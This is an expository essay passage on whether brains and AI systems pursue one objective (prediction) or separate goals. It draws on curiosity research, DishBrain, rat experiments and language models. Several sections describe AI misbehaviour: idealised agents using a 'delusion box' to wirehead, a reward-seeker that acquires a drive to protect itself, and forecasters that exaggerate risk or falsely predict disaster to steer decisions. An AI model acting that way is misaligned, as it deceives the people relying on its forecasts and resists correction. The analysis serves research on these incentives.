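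Abram Demski has a different objection, which applies even if the agent has some reason to explore. An agent that learns only to avoid later surprises will learn less than one that enjoys surprise. Engineers have found it useful to reward machines for entering unpredictable states, so Demski suspects that evolution did something similar rather than the exact opposite.

Demski doubts that Worley's restless systems solve this, because they would have to overpower all the other parts of the brain, which work to avoid error. Whether they could depends on how strong each part is, which neither Demski nor Worley has measured. But the objection does show that once the theory adds a drive for surprise, it can no longer explain everything by the drive to avoid error, because the two drives oppose each other.

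### Agents that like surprise

Just as an agent that minimises surprise can get stuck in a dark room, an agent rewarded only for surprise can get stuck watching television static. It can't predict the static however long it watches, so the reward never runs out. Researchers have been trying to build curious machines since at least 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using a model's prediction errors to guide exploration, and they have repeatedly had to deal with this problem.

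In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues tried to make an agent ignore irrelevant noise. Their agent learned to work out which action it had taken by comparing what it saw before and after. It earned reward only for errors in predicting features of the scene that helped with this task. Leaves blowing in the wind don't help identify the agent's action, so it had little reason to represent them. The method helps less when the agent controls the noise. Yuri Burda and colleagues showed this in 2018 by putting a television in a simulated maze. Agents that could change the channel explored the maze much more slowly.

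A more general remedy is to reward learning progress, the rate at which the agent's errors shrink. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) credits Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues with recognising that improvement makes a better reward than the current level of error. An agent gets no reward for watching static or a room it already understands, because its predictions don't improve. People seem to prefer learning progress too. In experiments Gershman reviews, adults and four-year-olds preferred tasks on which they were getting better, which tend to be neither very easy nor very hard.

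Demski, too, thinks human curiosity probably follows the change in prediction error more closely than its size. Some supporters of active inference have adopted the same idea as a third reply to the dark room problem. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017), in *The feeling of grip*, accept that evolved predictions get people out of dark rooms, but think this doesn't explain why people enjoy play. They build on the proposal that people feel good when their prediction errors fall faster than expected and bad when the errors fall more slowly. For example, a conversation in a second language is pleasant when it goes better than expected, and getting around on crutches is frustrating because every journey takes longer than it used to.

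The comparison with expectations matters because an agent that simply added up every fall in its loss and subtracted every rise would do better to stay in the dark room. Moving to the piano would first raise its loss from 0 to 5 bits and later lower it to 2, for a total score of −2, while staying would score 0. A designer can avoid this problem by measuring progress at the piano only against earlier attempts at the piano. Kiverstein and colleagues can avoid it because an expected rise in loss need not feel bad. But then an agent that forecast its own progress perfectly would get no pleasure from it.

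Kiverstein and colleagues therefore have a plausible account of why learning feels good. But the pleasure depends on having errors to reduce, so the agent they describe no longer wants only small errors.

### Losing interest in a mastered goal

Gershman applies a similar idea to goals, proposing that an agent chooses both its actions and its goals to maximise expected prediction error. These errors concern future reward and can be positive or negative, so the agent seeks good surprises, whereas the agent watching television seeks surprises of every kind.

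At each moment, the agent has an estimate of the value of its current position, meaning the total reward still to come, with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay reduces a reward by a tenth, then:

prediction error = reward now + 0.9 × estimated value of the next position − estimated value of this position

Suppose a maze has a start, a corridor and a goal, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. The true value of the start is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. An agent that is still learning might underestimate the value of all three positions:

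| Position | Estimated value | Prediction error | Weight for delay | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Corridor | 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Goal | 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.405 |

The weighted errors add up to 0.51, which is also the true value of the start, 0.81, minus its estimated value, 0.3. This is no coincidence. The estimate for the corridor adds 0.9 × 0.4 to the first error and, after weighting, subtracts 0.9 × 0.4 from the second. The estimate for the goal cancels in the same way. Only the rewards and the first estimate remain:

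expected prediction error = true value − estimated value

While the estimate stays fixed, subtracting it doesn't change which actions are best, so the agent heads for the goal as efficiently as an ordinary reward-seeker. As the agent learns, the estimate rises towards 0.81 and the difference shrinks to zero. The agent then has no reason to run the maze again, although the reward at the end hasn't changed. An ordinary reward-seeker would keep repeating the route.

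The same rule makes the agent choose goals of moderate difficulty. A goal it has mastered is worth nothing, and so is one it correctly regards as hopeless. If it estimates a third goal at 0.3 but would achieve 0.6 by trying, that goal is worth the difference, 0.3. Gershman connects this with children's play. In one experiment, researchers put a box of stickers at the end of a spiral on the floor. Children told to fetch the stickers walked straight to the box, but most of those invited to play followed the spiral.

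A pure version of this agent would starve, because it would lose interest in food once it knew how to get it. Gershman therefore suggests mixing the two objectives. If ordinary value has a weight of 0.2, the agent still values a mastered goal at a fifth of its true value. It keeps eating, but only because it also has an ordinary desire for food.

Another difficulty is how the agent could know that a surprise is coming. If it has good reason to expect 0.6 from a goal, it should raise its estimate to 0.6, and the expected surprise disappears. Gershman assumes that the estimate is frozen or changes slowly. This makes the mathematics work, but it requires one part of the mind to have information that another part does not yet have.

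The formula also predicts that an agent that overestimates its prospects will put off bad news, and that one that underestimates them will seek news early. (Gershman says at one point that overestimates make the expected error positive, but under the formula they make it negative, which fits this prediction better.) People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid testing. Pigeons, by contrast, have given up half their food to get a coloured light that signalled whether food was coming. Gershman suggests that a delay between the light and the food makes pigeons underestimate the food's value, and the preference is strongest when the delay is long. Without such independent evidence, a theorist could explain either behaviour by assuming whichever misjudgement fits it.

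### Four agents and a delusion box

The agents discussed so far change their surroundings but not their own senses. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), consider agents that can do both. Each has a "delusion box", which can replace the signals from the world with any others before the agent receives them. The agents are idealised, with unlimited computing power, and differ only in what they value and how they weigh the future.

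| Agent | What it values | Does it keep using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A reward signal between 0 and 1 | Yes, to set the signal to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observing that its goal is achieved, as soon as possible | Yes, to produce that observation |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make every observation predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible descriptions of the world | No, because the box hides the world |

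The reward-seeker starts using the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. If it could earn an average reward of 0.5 honestly, a probability of two-thirds is enough. The goal-seeker needs much less confidence, because each step of delay halves the value of success. If the box can show it a convincing success in three steps and real success takes ten, it will use the box even if it thinks there is only a 1% chance that the box exists.

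The prediction-seeker uses the box because the world is complicated. It makes some mistakes while learning that it has the box, but far fewer than it would make while learning everything else. It then programs the box to produce a simple sequence, which it can predict without error from then on. The reward-seeker can falsify only its reward and keep observing the world, but the prediction-seeker has to replace everything it observes, so it ends up in the equivalent of a dark room, unable to see the world.

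The knowledge-seeker would learn nothing by reading its own program, so it keeps observing the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) develops the idea into an agent that needs no teacher and explores its world optimally. But in Ring and Orseau's comparison, every possible world is a program that always responds to the same actions with the same observations. Their agent chooses actions that make its observations as varied as possible, so in a world with randomness it could end up watching a television that shows random noise.

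Their result for the goal-seeker depends on how they define its goal. It wants to *observe* success, and the box can supply that observation. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining utility on the agent's model of its environment instead. An agent that wants a real house to exist, and knows what the box does, gains nothing from using the box to see one. This makes the agent depend on an accurate model, but a badly wrong model causes trouble for an agent with any utility function. The same fix is harder to apply to a predictor, because its target is for its predictions to match its own observations.

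Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agents' programs, so that they can in effect die. The reward-seeker now has a reason to protect itself, and in a simplified case it behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. The predictor faces what they call a "cruel dilemma", because it must observe the real environment to protect itself, but doing so leads to prediction errors. Ring and Orseau present these as informal arguments about ideal agents. The arguments show that wanting accurate predictions and wanting to know the truth can lead to opposite behaviour.

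### Forecasts that change what happens

A predictor can make the world more predictable without a delusion box if people act on its forecasts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) uses "performative prediction" for cases in which making a prediction can change reality. A forecast can make itself false, as when an app recommends a road as the fastest and so many drivers take it that it jams. It can also make itself true, as when a forecast that a bank will fail leads customers to withdraw their money.

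Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening. An honest forecast of 60% has an average log loss of 0.971 bits. If announcing 95% would raise the true chance to 95%, the loss would fall to 0.286 bits. A predictor that takes this reduction into account has acquired the goal of changing the outcome through its announcement. The goal doesn't favour either outcome, because announcing 5% would reduce the loss by the same amount if it lowered the true chance to 5%.

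Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI system announces the probability of a run on a bank. Readers respond according to a formula:

actual chance = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

Here *p* is the announced chance. A forecast is honest if the actual chance equals the announced one, which happens at three points. Applying log loss to the example gives:

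| Announced chance | Actual chance | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.469 bits |
| 60% | 60% | 0.971 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 0.469 bits |
| 97% | 94% | 0.364 bits |

The forecast with the lowest loss is about 97%. It exaggerates the danger and makes a bank run very likely, whereas a forecast of 10% would have made one unlikely. The guarantee that a strictly proper scoring rule rewards only honesty assumes that the forecast has no effect on the outcome.

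Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single honest forecast in which a dishonest forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is at an extreme. In their simulations with a squared-error score, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honesty, provided the forecast's influence is limited, but no rule can do this for questions with three or more possible answers. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model with yes-or-no outcomes.

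### Which training set-ups reward influence

Whether a real predictor would learn to manipulate people depends on how its designers train it. Demski explored this in a story about a machine called Predict-O-Matic, whose makers argue about what it will do. An intern points out that several forecasts might each come true if announced, so the machine would have to choose between them. A mathematician replies that it isn't choosing, since training only makes its outputs more like what happened before. An economist compares it to a market in which traders profit from surprises. Each character describes a different set-up, and Demski doesn't fully endorse any of their arguments.

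The safest set-up trains the model on past data. If a program compares each forecast with a recorded answer and nobody sees the forecast, the forecast can't affect the answer. The model may influence events after training, but that influence played no part in shaping the model.

A second set-up publishes forecasts, records the results and retrains the model to match them. Suppose the newspaper covers many similar banks and always replaces its forecast with the last observed rate of bank runs. If it starts at 50%, the actual rate is 47.6%, and the forecasts drift down to 10%. If it starts at 70%, the actual rate is 71.8%, and they drift up to 90%. The machine causes bank runs in the second case, but not in order to improve its score. It never tries 97%, since the observed rate would then be 94% and the next forecast would match that. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this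 kind lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts, although Demski notes that in general the forecasts may also cycle.

A predictor can drift like this without any model of itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a hypothetical case in which operators keep asking the same question and the predictor treats each earlier answer as another fact about the world. Eventually it reaches an answer that stays true once given.

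A predictor's accuracy can rise even without retraining. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people made the same kind of choice five times while an AI system predicted what they would do. The system's method of predicting never changed, but its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants adapted to its predictions. A rise in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a predictor has learned anything, and no evidence that it had the goal of influencing anyone.

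A training set-up rewards influence if it publishes a forecast, waits for the outcome and then strengthens whatever led to a good score. This is reinforcement learning with accuracy as the reward. If the newspaper's system sometimes published 97%, it would learn that this scored better than 90%. The newspaper would also reward influence if it ran several models and kept the one with the best published record, even if it trained each model on past data.

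Suppose traders in a prediction market earn the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which they raise the probability of the outcome that occurs. A trader who raises an event from 60% to 95% and then makes it happen earns 0.66 bits. A trader who raises an event from 5% to 95% and makes it happen earns 4.25 bits. Traders who can act outside the market therefore profit most from causing events that others think unlikely. Oesterheld and colleagues find that prediction markets lead to nearly honest forecasts, but in their model traders influence outcomes only through the forecasts.

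Sometimes no forecast can be correct once it is announced. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above one half. A forecast above one half leads to distancing, which prevents the cases, while any other forecast leads to no distancing, and the cases occur. Every forecast is therefore wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by making two forecasts, one for each policy. Both can be correct, because the announcement affects cases only through the policy.

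Ordinary scoring rules can still reward manipulation here. If one policy has a less predictable outcome, a forecaster can falsely predict that it will be disastrous. The government will then choose the other policy, and nobody will find out that the forecaster lied. Boeken and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, giving the forecaster a stake in how well the decision turns out, alongside a score for accuracy.

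Their other remedy is to score only the divergence between the forecast and the distribution of outcomes it leads to. This removes the entropy from the log loss, so the forecaster is no longer rewarded for making the world more predictable. Forecasts of 60% and 95% both score zero if they match the true chance, so the forecaster gains nothing by making a 60% event 95% likely. But the divergence is hard to measure. If two similar banks receive the same forecast and fail or survive independently, the product of the forecast's errors for the two banks is, on average, the squared distance between the forecast and the true chance. This calculation needs two outcomes, so we can't use it to score a forecast about a one-off election.

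## Evidence from animals and living neurons

Engineers can choose a forecaster's objective, but researchers have to infer a rat's from its behaviour. One way to do this is to let an animal learn something while it has no use for the knowledge, and then change what it needs or what it can get. If prediction and goal pursuit are separate, the animal should learn anyway, and its choices should change as soon as its needs do.

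### Exploring a maze without food

In the first half of the twentieth century, most psychologists thought that animals learned by strengthening connections between stimuli and responses. According to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, they compared the brain to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. If only rewards strengthen these connections, a rat that finds no food in a maze should learn little about it.

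Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze, in an experiment that *Tell me why* describes. The first group found food at the end from the first day and steadily got faster. The second never found food and improved little. The third found none for ten days, and then food appeared on the eleventh. These rats went on to become faster than the first group. They had apparently been learning the layout during the ten days without food, which psychologists call latent learning.

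The strongest defence of the reward theory is that the maze always offered some reward, because reaching the end got the rats out of it. *Tell me why* mentions this small reward to explain why even the second group improved a little. The escape could also have taught the third group something about the route. But it doesn't explain why their speed changed so much once food appeared, unless what a rat knows is separate from what it currently has a reason to do.

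A rat could also show latent learning without a map of the maze. It could store, for each place, how often it tends to visit every other place afterwards. Researchers call this a successor representation, and it gives each place a value:

value of a place = Σ expected later visits to each place × reward there

Suppose an exploring rat turns left at a junction half the time and reaches a dead end one step later. If a visit one step later is weighted by 0.9, the rat stores 0.45 for that dead end. When it finds food worth 1 unit there, the junction's value immediately becomes 0.45. If the rat had turned left 80% of the time, the value would be 0.72.

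What a rat does while exploring should therefore affect how well it learns later. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* discusses an experiment by Karn and Munn in which some rats only got used to confinement, while another group explored the maze for five days, with each trial ending at the empty place where food would later be. The type of experience significantly affected later learning. So latent learning is weaker evidence for a map than Tolman thought, but the formula still separates prediction from goals, because rats can learn the expected visits without food, while the rewards depend on what they need.

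Tolman's other famous evidence for maps has held up less well. In the sunburst maze, 56 rats learned a winding route to food, and Tolman then blocked it to see whether they would choose a new path that led straight there. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis, reports poor replicability and little evidence for shortcutting. A lamp also stood behind the food, so a rat could have found the right direction by heading for the light.

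Latent learning is evidence against the idea that animals learn only from reward, but not against active inference, which also predicts that animals will explore for information.

### Linking two neutral events

Sensory preconditioning tests the same idea without a maze. A rat first hears a tone followed by a light, neither of which matters to it. Later, the light comes with food. The experimenter then plays the tone alone, and the rat goes to the food cup, although the tone has never come with food. It must have learned the link between tone and light before either was useful.

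The method also works with unpleasant events. In *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships* (Roughley, Marcus and Killcross, 2021), rats experienced pairs of neutral stimuli, and then one stimulus of the pair came with a mild shock. The rats became afraid of both. The fear depended on the earlier pairing, so it wasn't a general fear of anything new.

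A defender of reward learning could reply that the light reminds the rat of the tone while it is eating, so the tone acquires value of its own. If so, the rat should work to hear the tone, as animals do for cues that have become rewarding in themselves. *Preconditioned cues have no value* concludes that the tone has no such value. Because the same tone makes the rat expect food, this result separates prediction from value more clearly than latent learning does.

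### Craving a taste that was disgusting

The salt experiments change an animal's needs while its information stays the same. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013), rats learned that the appearance of a metal lever meant an unpleasantly salty liquid was about to enter their mouths, and they learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then depleted the rats' sodium for the first time in the animals' lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached it and gnawed on it, although they had only ever found the salty liquid disgusting.

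Robinson and Berridge present their result as a challenge to the view, which they call dominant in addiction research, that a rat stores a single value for each cue and changes it only after tasting what follows. On this view, if the lever has a value of −1 before the rat loses sodium, it should still have that value when it reappears, and the rat should avoid it at first.

Earlier experiments had found something similar with flavours. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* reviews studies in which rats tasted salt mixed with something bitter or sour. When the rats later lacked sodium, they sought out the bitter or sour liquid even without salt in it. Some had never tasted salt while lacking sodium, so they could not have learned from experience that it would be pleasant in that state.

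Error control explains the change of attitude well. Suppose a rat's set point for sodium is 10 units, each squirt adds 4, and the rat's discomfort is the square of its distance from the set point. A squirt raises discomfort from 0 to 16 if the rat is already at 10 units, but lowers it from 36 to 4 if the rat is at 4 units. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* builds a homeostatic reinforcement learner with a drive of this kind. The set point alone can't explain why the rat approaches a lever, because the rat must also have learned that the lever predicts salt.

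The result fits the view that beliefs and desires are separate, because the rat starts wanting something it used to avoid without needing a new belief about what the lever predicts. This is the reverse of the contaminated water example, in which an animal has to stop wanting something it used to drink.

A supporter of active inference can answer that the rat has a fixed prediction about its sodium level, like the one about blood sugar, and seeks salt to make it come true. But rats have an evolved appetite for sodium, so the result may not extend to needs for which they have no such appetite.

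A modified reward learner can also reproduce the result. The model in *Reward Bases* stores a separate prediction for each type of reward and multiplies each prediction by a weight that depends on the animal's current need. If the rat expects 1 unit of salt from the lever, changing salt's weight from −1 to 1 immediately changes the lever's value from −1 to 1. A rat that learned this way would need no map of its world, but it would still store its predictions of rewards separately from how much it wants them.

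### What dopamine neurons signal

On the standard account, dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, which is positive when things turn out better than the animal expected. Suppose a drop of juice is worth 1 unit. If it arrives without warning, the error is 1. Once a light reliably predicts the juice, the error occurs when the light appears, because the light arrives without warning, and the juice produces no error. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is −1. In Byrnes's account of the brain, the striatum learns from these errors.

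This dopamine signal is a prediction error about reward, not sensory events in general. Roughley and colleagues gave rats drugs that block either of two types of dopamine receptor, then paired neutral stimuli, such as a tone and a light. The rats learned less about the link, which would be unexpected if dopamine only signalled errors in predicting reward. But the drugs act throughout the body, so they may have made the rats less attentive instead of interfering with the learning itself.

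*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* provides more direct evidence from an experiment that activated rats' dopamine neurons. A short burst of dopamine helped the rats learn what a cue predicted, so they went to the food cup more often. The rats did not work to get the cue, though they should have if the dopamine had added value to it.

A second experiment in that paper tested the two accounts against each other. Rats usually receive about 12 pairings of the neutral cues. A few pairings strengthen their later response, but 48 weaken it. If dopamine adds value, activating the neurons on many pairings should strengthen the response. If it speeds up learning about the cues, the weakening should come sooner. The paper reports the second result, that dopamine speeds up this overlearning without adding value.

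Dopamine neurons also seem to use information the animal has worked out indirectly. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* describes a sensory preconditioning experiment in which they responded to a cue that had never been paired with reward, only with a second cue that was later paired with it. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that once rats had eaten their fill, a cue for food quickly produced less dopamine, even though the cue had not been paired with food again. In an experiment that *Reward Bases* analyses, the response to a cue for a devalued reward was already lower on the first trial. The simplest model of reward learning can't explain this, because it changes a cue's value only after another reward.

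These findings make it harder to assign sensory prediction to the cortex and reward to dopamine, but that is a conclusion about anatomy, and it doesn't settle whether the brain has one objective or two. Even if dopamine signals prediction errors of every kind, the brain could use it to train two systems with different objectives. And signals that depend on reward don't show that reward is a separate objective if, as active inference holds, rewards are themselves predictions.

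Dopamine may not be necessary for every kind of wanting. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons respond differently to salt when an animal lacks sodium. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, changed how much water the animals drank but not their appetite for salt. The neurons' activity therefore reflects the need for sodium, but it is not the only thing that drives the animal to satisfy that need.

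### Neurons in a dish

Whole animals have evolved needs such as hunger, so any preference they show could come from reward. Neurons in a dish have no body to feed. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) used a layer of these neurons to test the idea from active inference that a network should learn to avoid unpredictable input.

The DishBrain system connected cortical neurons from mouse embryos or human stem cells to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Eight electrodes stimulated the neurons to indicate where the ball was, with more frequent pulses as it came closer. Activity in different areas of the culture moved the paddle up or down. When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered a regular burst of pulses for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the neurons received four seconds of pulses at random times and places,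 followed by a rest. The ball then restarted in a random direction.

Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the rest. Rallies were longer on average in the later period, both in the 101 sessions with mouse neurons (*t* = 6.15) and in the 138 with human neurons (*t* = 10.44). If the tests were paired by session, these figures correspond to average improvements of about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations. Aces, in which the paddle never hit the ball, became rarer in both groups. The neurons still hit the ball only about once per rally on average, so "learning to play Pong" overstates their skill.

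None of the controls improved. They included dishes without cells, electrically inactive kidney cells, neurons that received no information about the ball, and a simulated paddle that moved at random. The random paddle moved more than the neurons' paddle, so movement alone can't explain the improvement.

Two details weaken the result. The human neurons began significantly worse than the empty dishes, which made their improvement look larger, although they finished ahead of every control group. The 239 neuron sessions also came from only 20 cultures. Sessions from the same culture are likely to be similar, so treating them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

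A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback:

| Condition | After a hit | After a miss | Did rallies lengthen significantly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus | Regular burst of pulses | Random pulses, then a restart | Yes |
| Silent | No extra signal | Silence, then a restart | No |
| No feedback | No extra signal | The ball bounces and play continues | No |

The silent condition resembles a dark room that lasts a few seconds. If the neurons preferred predictable input, they might have learned to miss. Kagan and colleagues reply that a miss still led to uncertainty, because the ball restarted in a random direction. In the last 15 minutes, neurons in the silent condition did better than those with no feedback, which fits this explanation.

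Kagan and colleagues also measured the neurons' own activity, and these results fit less well. They used the entropy of this activity as a rough measure of surprise and expected it to rise after random pulses, which it did. But it rose even more after silence, although silence led to less learning. They accept that minimising entropy may be too simple an account and call their evidence supportive but not conclusive.

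The random pulses were also twice the voltage of the regular ones and went on for 40 times as long, so the stimuli differed in more than predictability. The random pulses may have disrupted the connections that produced a miss, while the rapid burst after a hit may have strengthened the connections that had just been active. Kagan and colleagues discuss this possibility and think it could be how neurons reduce free energy. But it could equally be a local rule for changing connections that doesn't depend on predictability. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by matching the voltage, length and number of pulses after hits and misses, so that only their regularity differed.

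### Criticism and later experiments

Much of the published criticism concerned the words "sentience" and "intelligence". *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023), signed by thirty researchers, objects to the central claim that the neurons displayed "intelligent and sentient behavior". The neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones told the Science Media Centre (2022) that the results were interesting but were "simple" circuit responses.

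Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentience" in a modest technical sense, which their original paper defined as being responsive to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. That answers the charge that they claimed the neurons had feelings, but a word that needs this much explanation was a poor choice for a title. The exchange has little bearing on whether the neurons learned, or why.

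A more serious challenge comes from Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024), who connected a water-based gel to Pong in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*. An electric field at the ball's position attracted charged particles, and the computer placed the paddle where it estimated the current through the gel was highest. The particles spread out slowly afterwards, so the ball's earlier positions continued to affect the paddle. Over 21 runs, the average rally rose from 4.3 hits to a peak of 5.1 after about 29 minutes. In the middle of the court, the hit rate rose from 50% to 60%.

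The gel received no separate reward or punishment for hits and misses. Strong and colleagues tested versions with scrambled or disconnected signals, and conclude that these controls support their account of the improvement. One can't compare the gel's rallies with the neurons' directly, because the games differed and the gel's paddle covered a third of the court. But the gel shows that play can improve over time without an objective for either prediction or reward. Strong and colleagues describe the particles as reducing free energy, but this is a physical quantity made up of electrical and chemical energy, not a measure of how well a model predicts its input.

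The evidence of learning is stronger for the neurons than for the gel because the neurons' improvement depended on the consequences of hits and misses. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) compared how quickly neurons and artificial systems learned. A culture played about 70 rallies in 20 minutes, so the researchers gave three standard deep reinforcement learning methods, including DQN and A2C, 70 rallies too. The neurons achieved longer rallies on average, and only their rallies lengthened significantly. Both results held whether the artificial systems received the whole screen as input or only a few numbers that gave the ball's position.

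Given tens of thousands of rallies, all three artificial methods overtook the neurons. The comparison is good evidence that the neurons learn from fewer examples than these three methods. It doesn't rule out that the neurons are reinforcement learners, because a fast reinforcement learner would also have beaten these slow methods.

### Whether reward could explain the Pong result

In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) argue that reinforcement learning can't explain DishBrain, because nobody knows what a dish of neurons finds rewarding and so can't reward it. The free energy principle, by contrast, implies in advance that unpredictable input will be aversive.

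This is a fair point in favour of active inference, which suggested an experiment that reward theories hadn't, but it doesn't rule out reward. People rewarded dogs with food long before anyone knew how the reward worked in the brain. Strong and colleagues describe the patterned and random pulses in DishBrain as reward and punishment, and this description can be made exact by setting the reward equal to minus the surprise. A reinforcement learner with that reward would also try to hit the ball.

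However, if a theorist can call any effective stimulus a reward after seeing the result, reinforcement learning predicts nothing about which stimuli will work. Active inference would predict that neurons should learn to miss if misses brought regular pulses and hits brought random ones. A theory in which the rapid burst is rewarding makes the same prediction, so distinguishing the two theories would again require the matched stimuli. The standard dopamine account is less plausible here, because these cultures came from cortical cells, while the dopamine neurons in the animal studies are in the midbrain.

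### Simulated players with and without a goal

Friston and colleagues also simulated the experiment. Their agent saw a grid of 30 squares, each on or off, and could move a paddle one square at a time. Whenever it missed, all 30 squares received random input. If each square was equally likely to be on or off, this observation would carry 30 bits of ambiguity, compared with none for a fully predictable one. The agent had no preference for hits, but it ranked its actions by expected free energy, which penalises ambiguity, so it tried to avoid misses once it had learned what followed them.

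A second type of agent also had intended states, in which the paddle hits the ball. It worked backwards from these to find the states from which it could reach a hit in one step, then two, and so on. It then avoided actions that led to dead ends. Friston and colleagues call the first type of behaviour "sentient" and the second "intentional".

| Court | Intended states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 squares wide, 6 high | None | Rallies of up to 7 hits within two minutes |
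| 8 squares wide, 4 high | None | Rallies of up to 4 hits within two minutes |
| 8 squares wide, 4 high | Hitting the ball | Rallies of 4 to 6 hits after about a minute, fluent play after three |

On the wider court, the agent without a goal detected danger too late because it didn't look far enough ahead, and adding a goal solved this. The real neurons never played fluently, so Friston and colleagues suggest that they were sentient in this technical sense but not intentional.

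The simulations show that avoiding unpredictable input is enough to produce short rallies like those in the dish. Its designers called the agent "naïve", but they had built in the assumption that the game moves through a fixed cycle of 40 states, and there is no evidence that the neurons had anything similar. The agent's success with active inference also doesn't show that a reinforcement learner would fail.

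Error control is a simpler way to play. The ball and the paddle both move one square sideways at each step, so a paddle that got directly under the ball and followed it without delay would never miss again. Friston and colleagues mention this strategy and point out that their agents behave differently. The wider court is hard for an agent that only avoids ambiguity, but not every player needs to plan far ahead to do well on it.

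The second agent matters most for whether there is one objective or two. Both agents avoid uncertainty, but the second plays better because its designers told it which states to reach. Friston and colleagues compare this to telling a child what is expected of her. They say that the agent optimises no reward and is driven purely by reducing uncertainty. They distinguish its goals from rewards because the goals refer to hidden states of the world instead of observations. That is a real difference in design, but the agent still needed a goal that it had not acquired by learning to predict the game.

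## Evidence from trained AI systems

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then to succeed at tasks, so researchers can compare the model before and after it is trained on the second objective. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a large collection of text, and training adjusts the model to lower its log loss. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has not yet been trained to succeed at tasks.

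In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or, for mathematics and code, a program that checks the result. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, whereas reinforcement learning may give it a single score for thousands of tokens. In reinforcement learning the model also produces the text that is graded, while the text in pretraining stays the same whatever the model predicts.

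### A predictor that rarely sees its own effects

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue that a language model is already an active inference agent, though an unusual one. It has a generative model of its input, and training reduces its prediction error. It also acts, because people publish its words on websites, carry out its plans, feed its output into other software and pick up ideas from it. Some of these effects show up in new online text, which may be used to train a later model.

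A language model's outputs feed back only weakly into the training data of later models. An animal that moves its arm sees the arm move at once, but in 2023 developers trained a new generation of a model only about once a year, and most effects of the old model's words never reached the new one's training data. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think the passivity of language models is a matter of degree.

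Kulveit and colleagues use the comparison to explain why models present false information as fact. If you knew the world only from overheard conversations, which switched every few minutes to other speakers in other years, you couldn't tell whether a threat to heretics at swordpoint came from history, a fantasy tale or people playing a video game. To predict the next words, you would have to take all three possibilities seriously. A model's own words also become part of the text it is continuing, with nothing to mark them as its own. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the delusion in which people attribute their own movements to an outside force.

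Developers could strengthen the loop by training new models on web pages that older models wrote, fine-tuning them on conversations with users, or updating a model continuously from users' responses. Kulveit and colleagues predict that models would then learn more about themselves, much as someone watching dozens of security cameras could find themselves on the screens by waving a hand. They also predict that models would start changing the world to match their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents.

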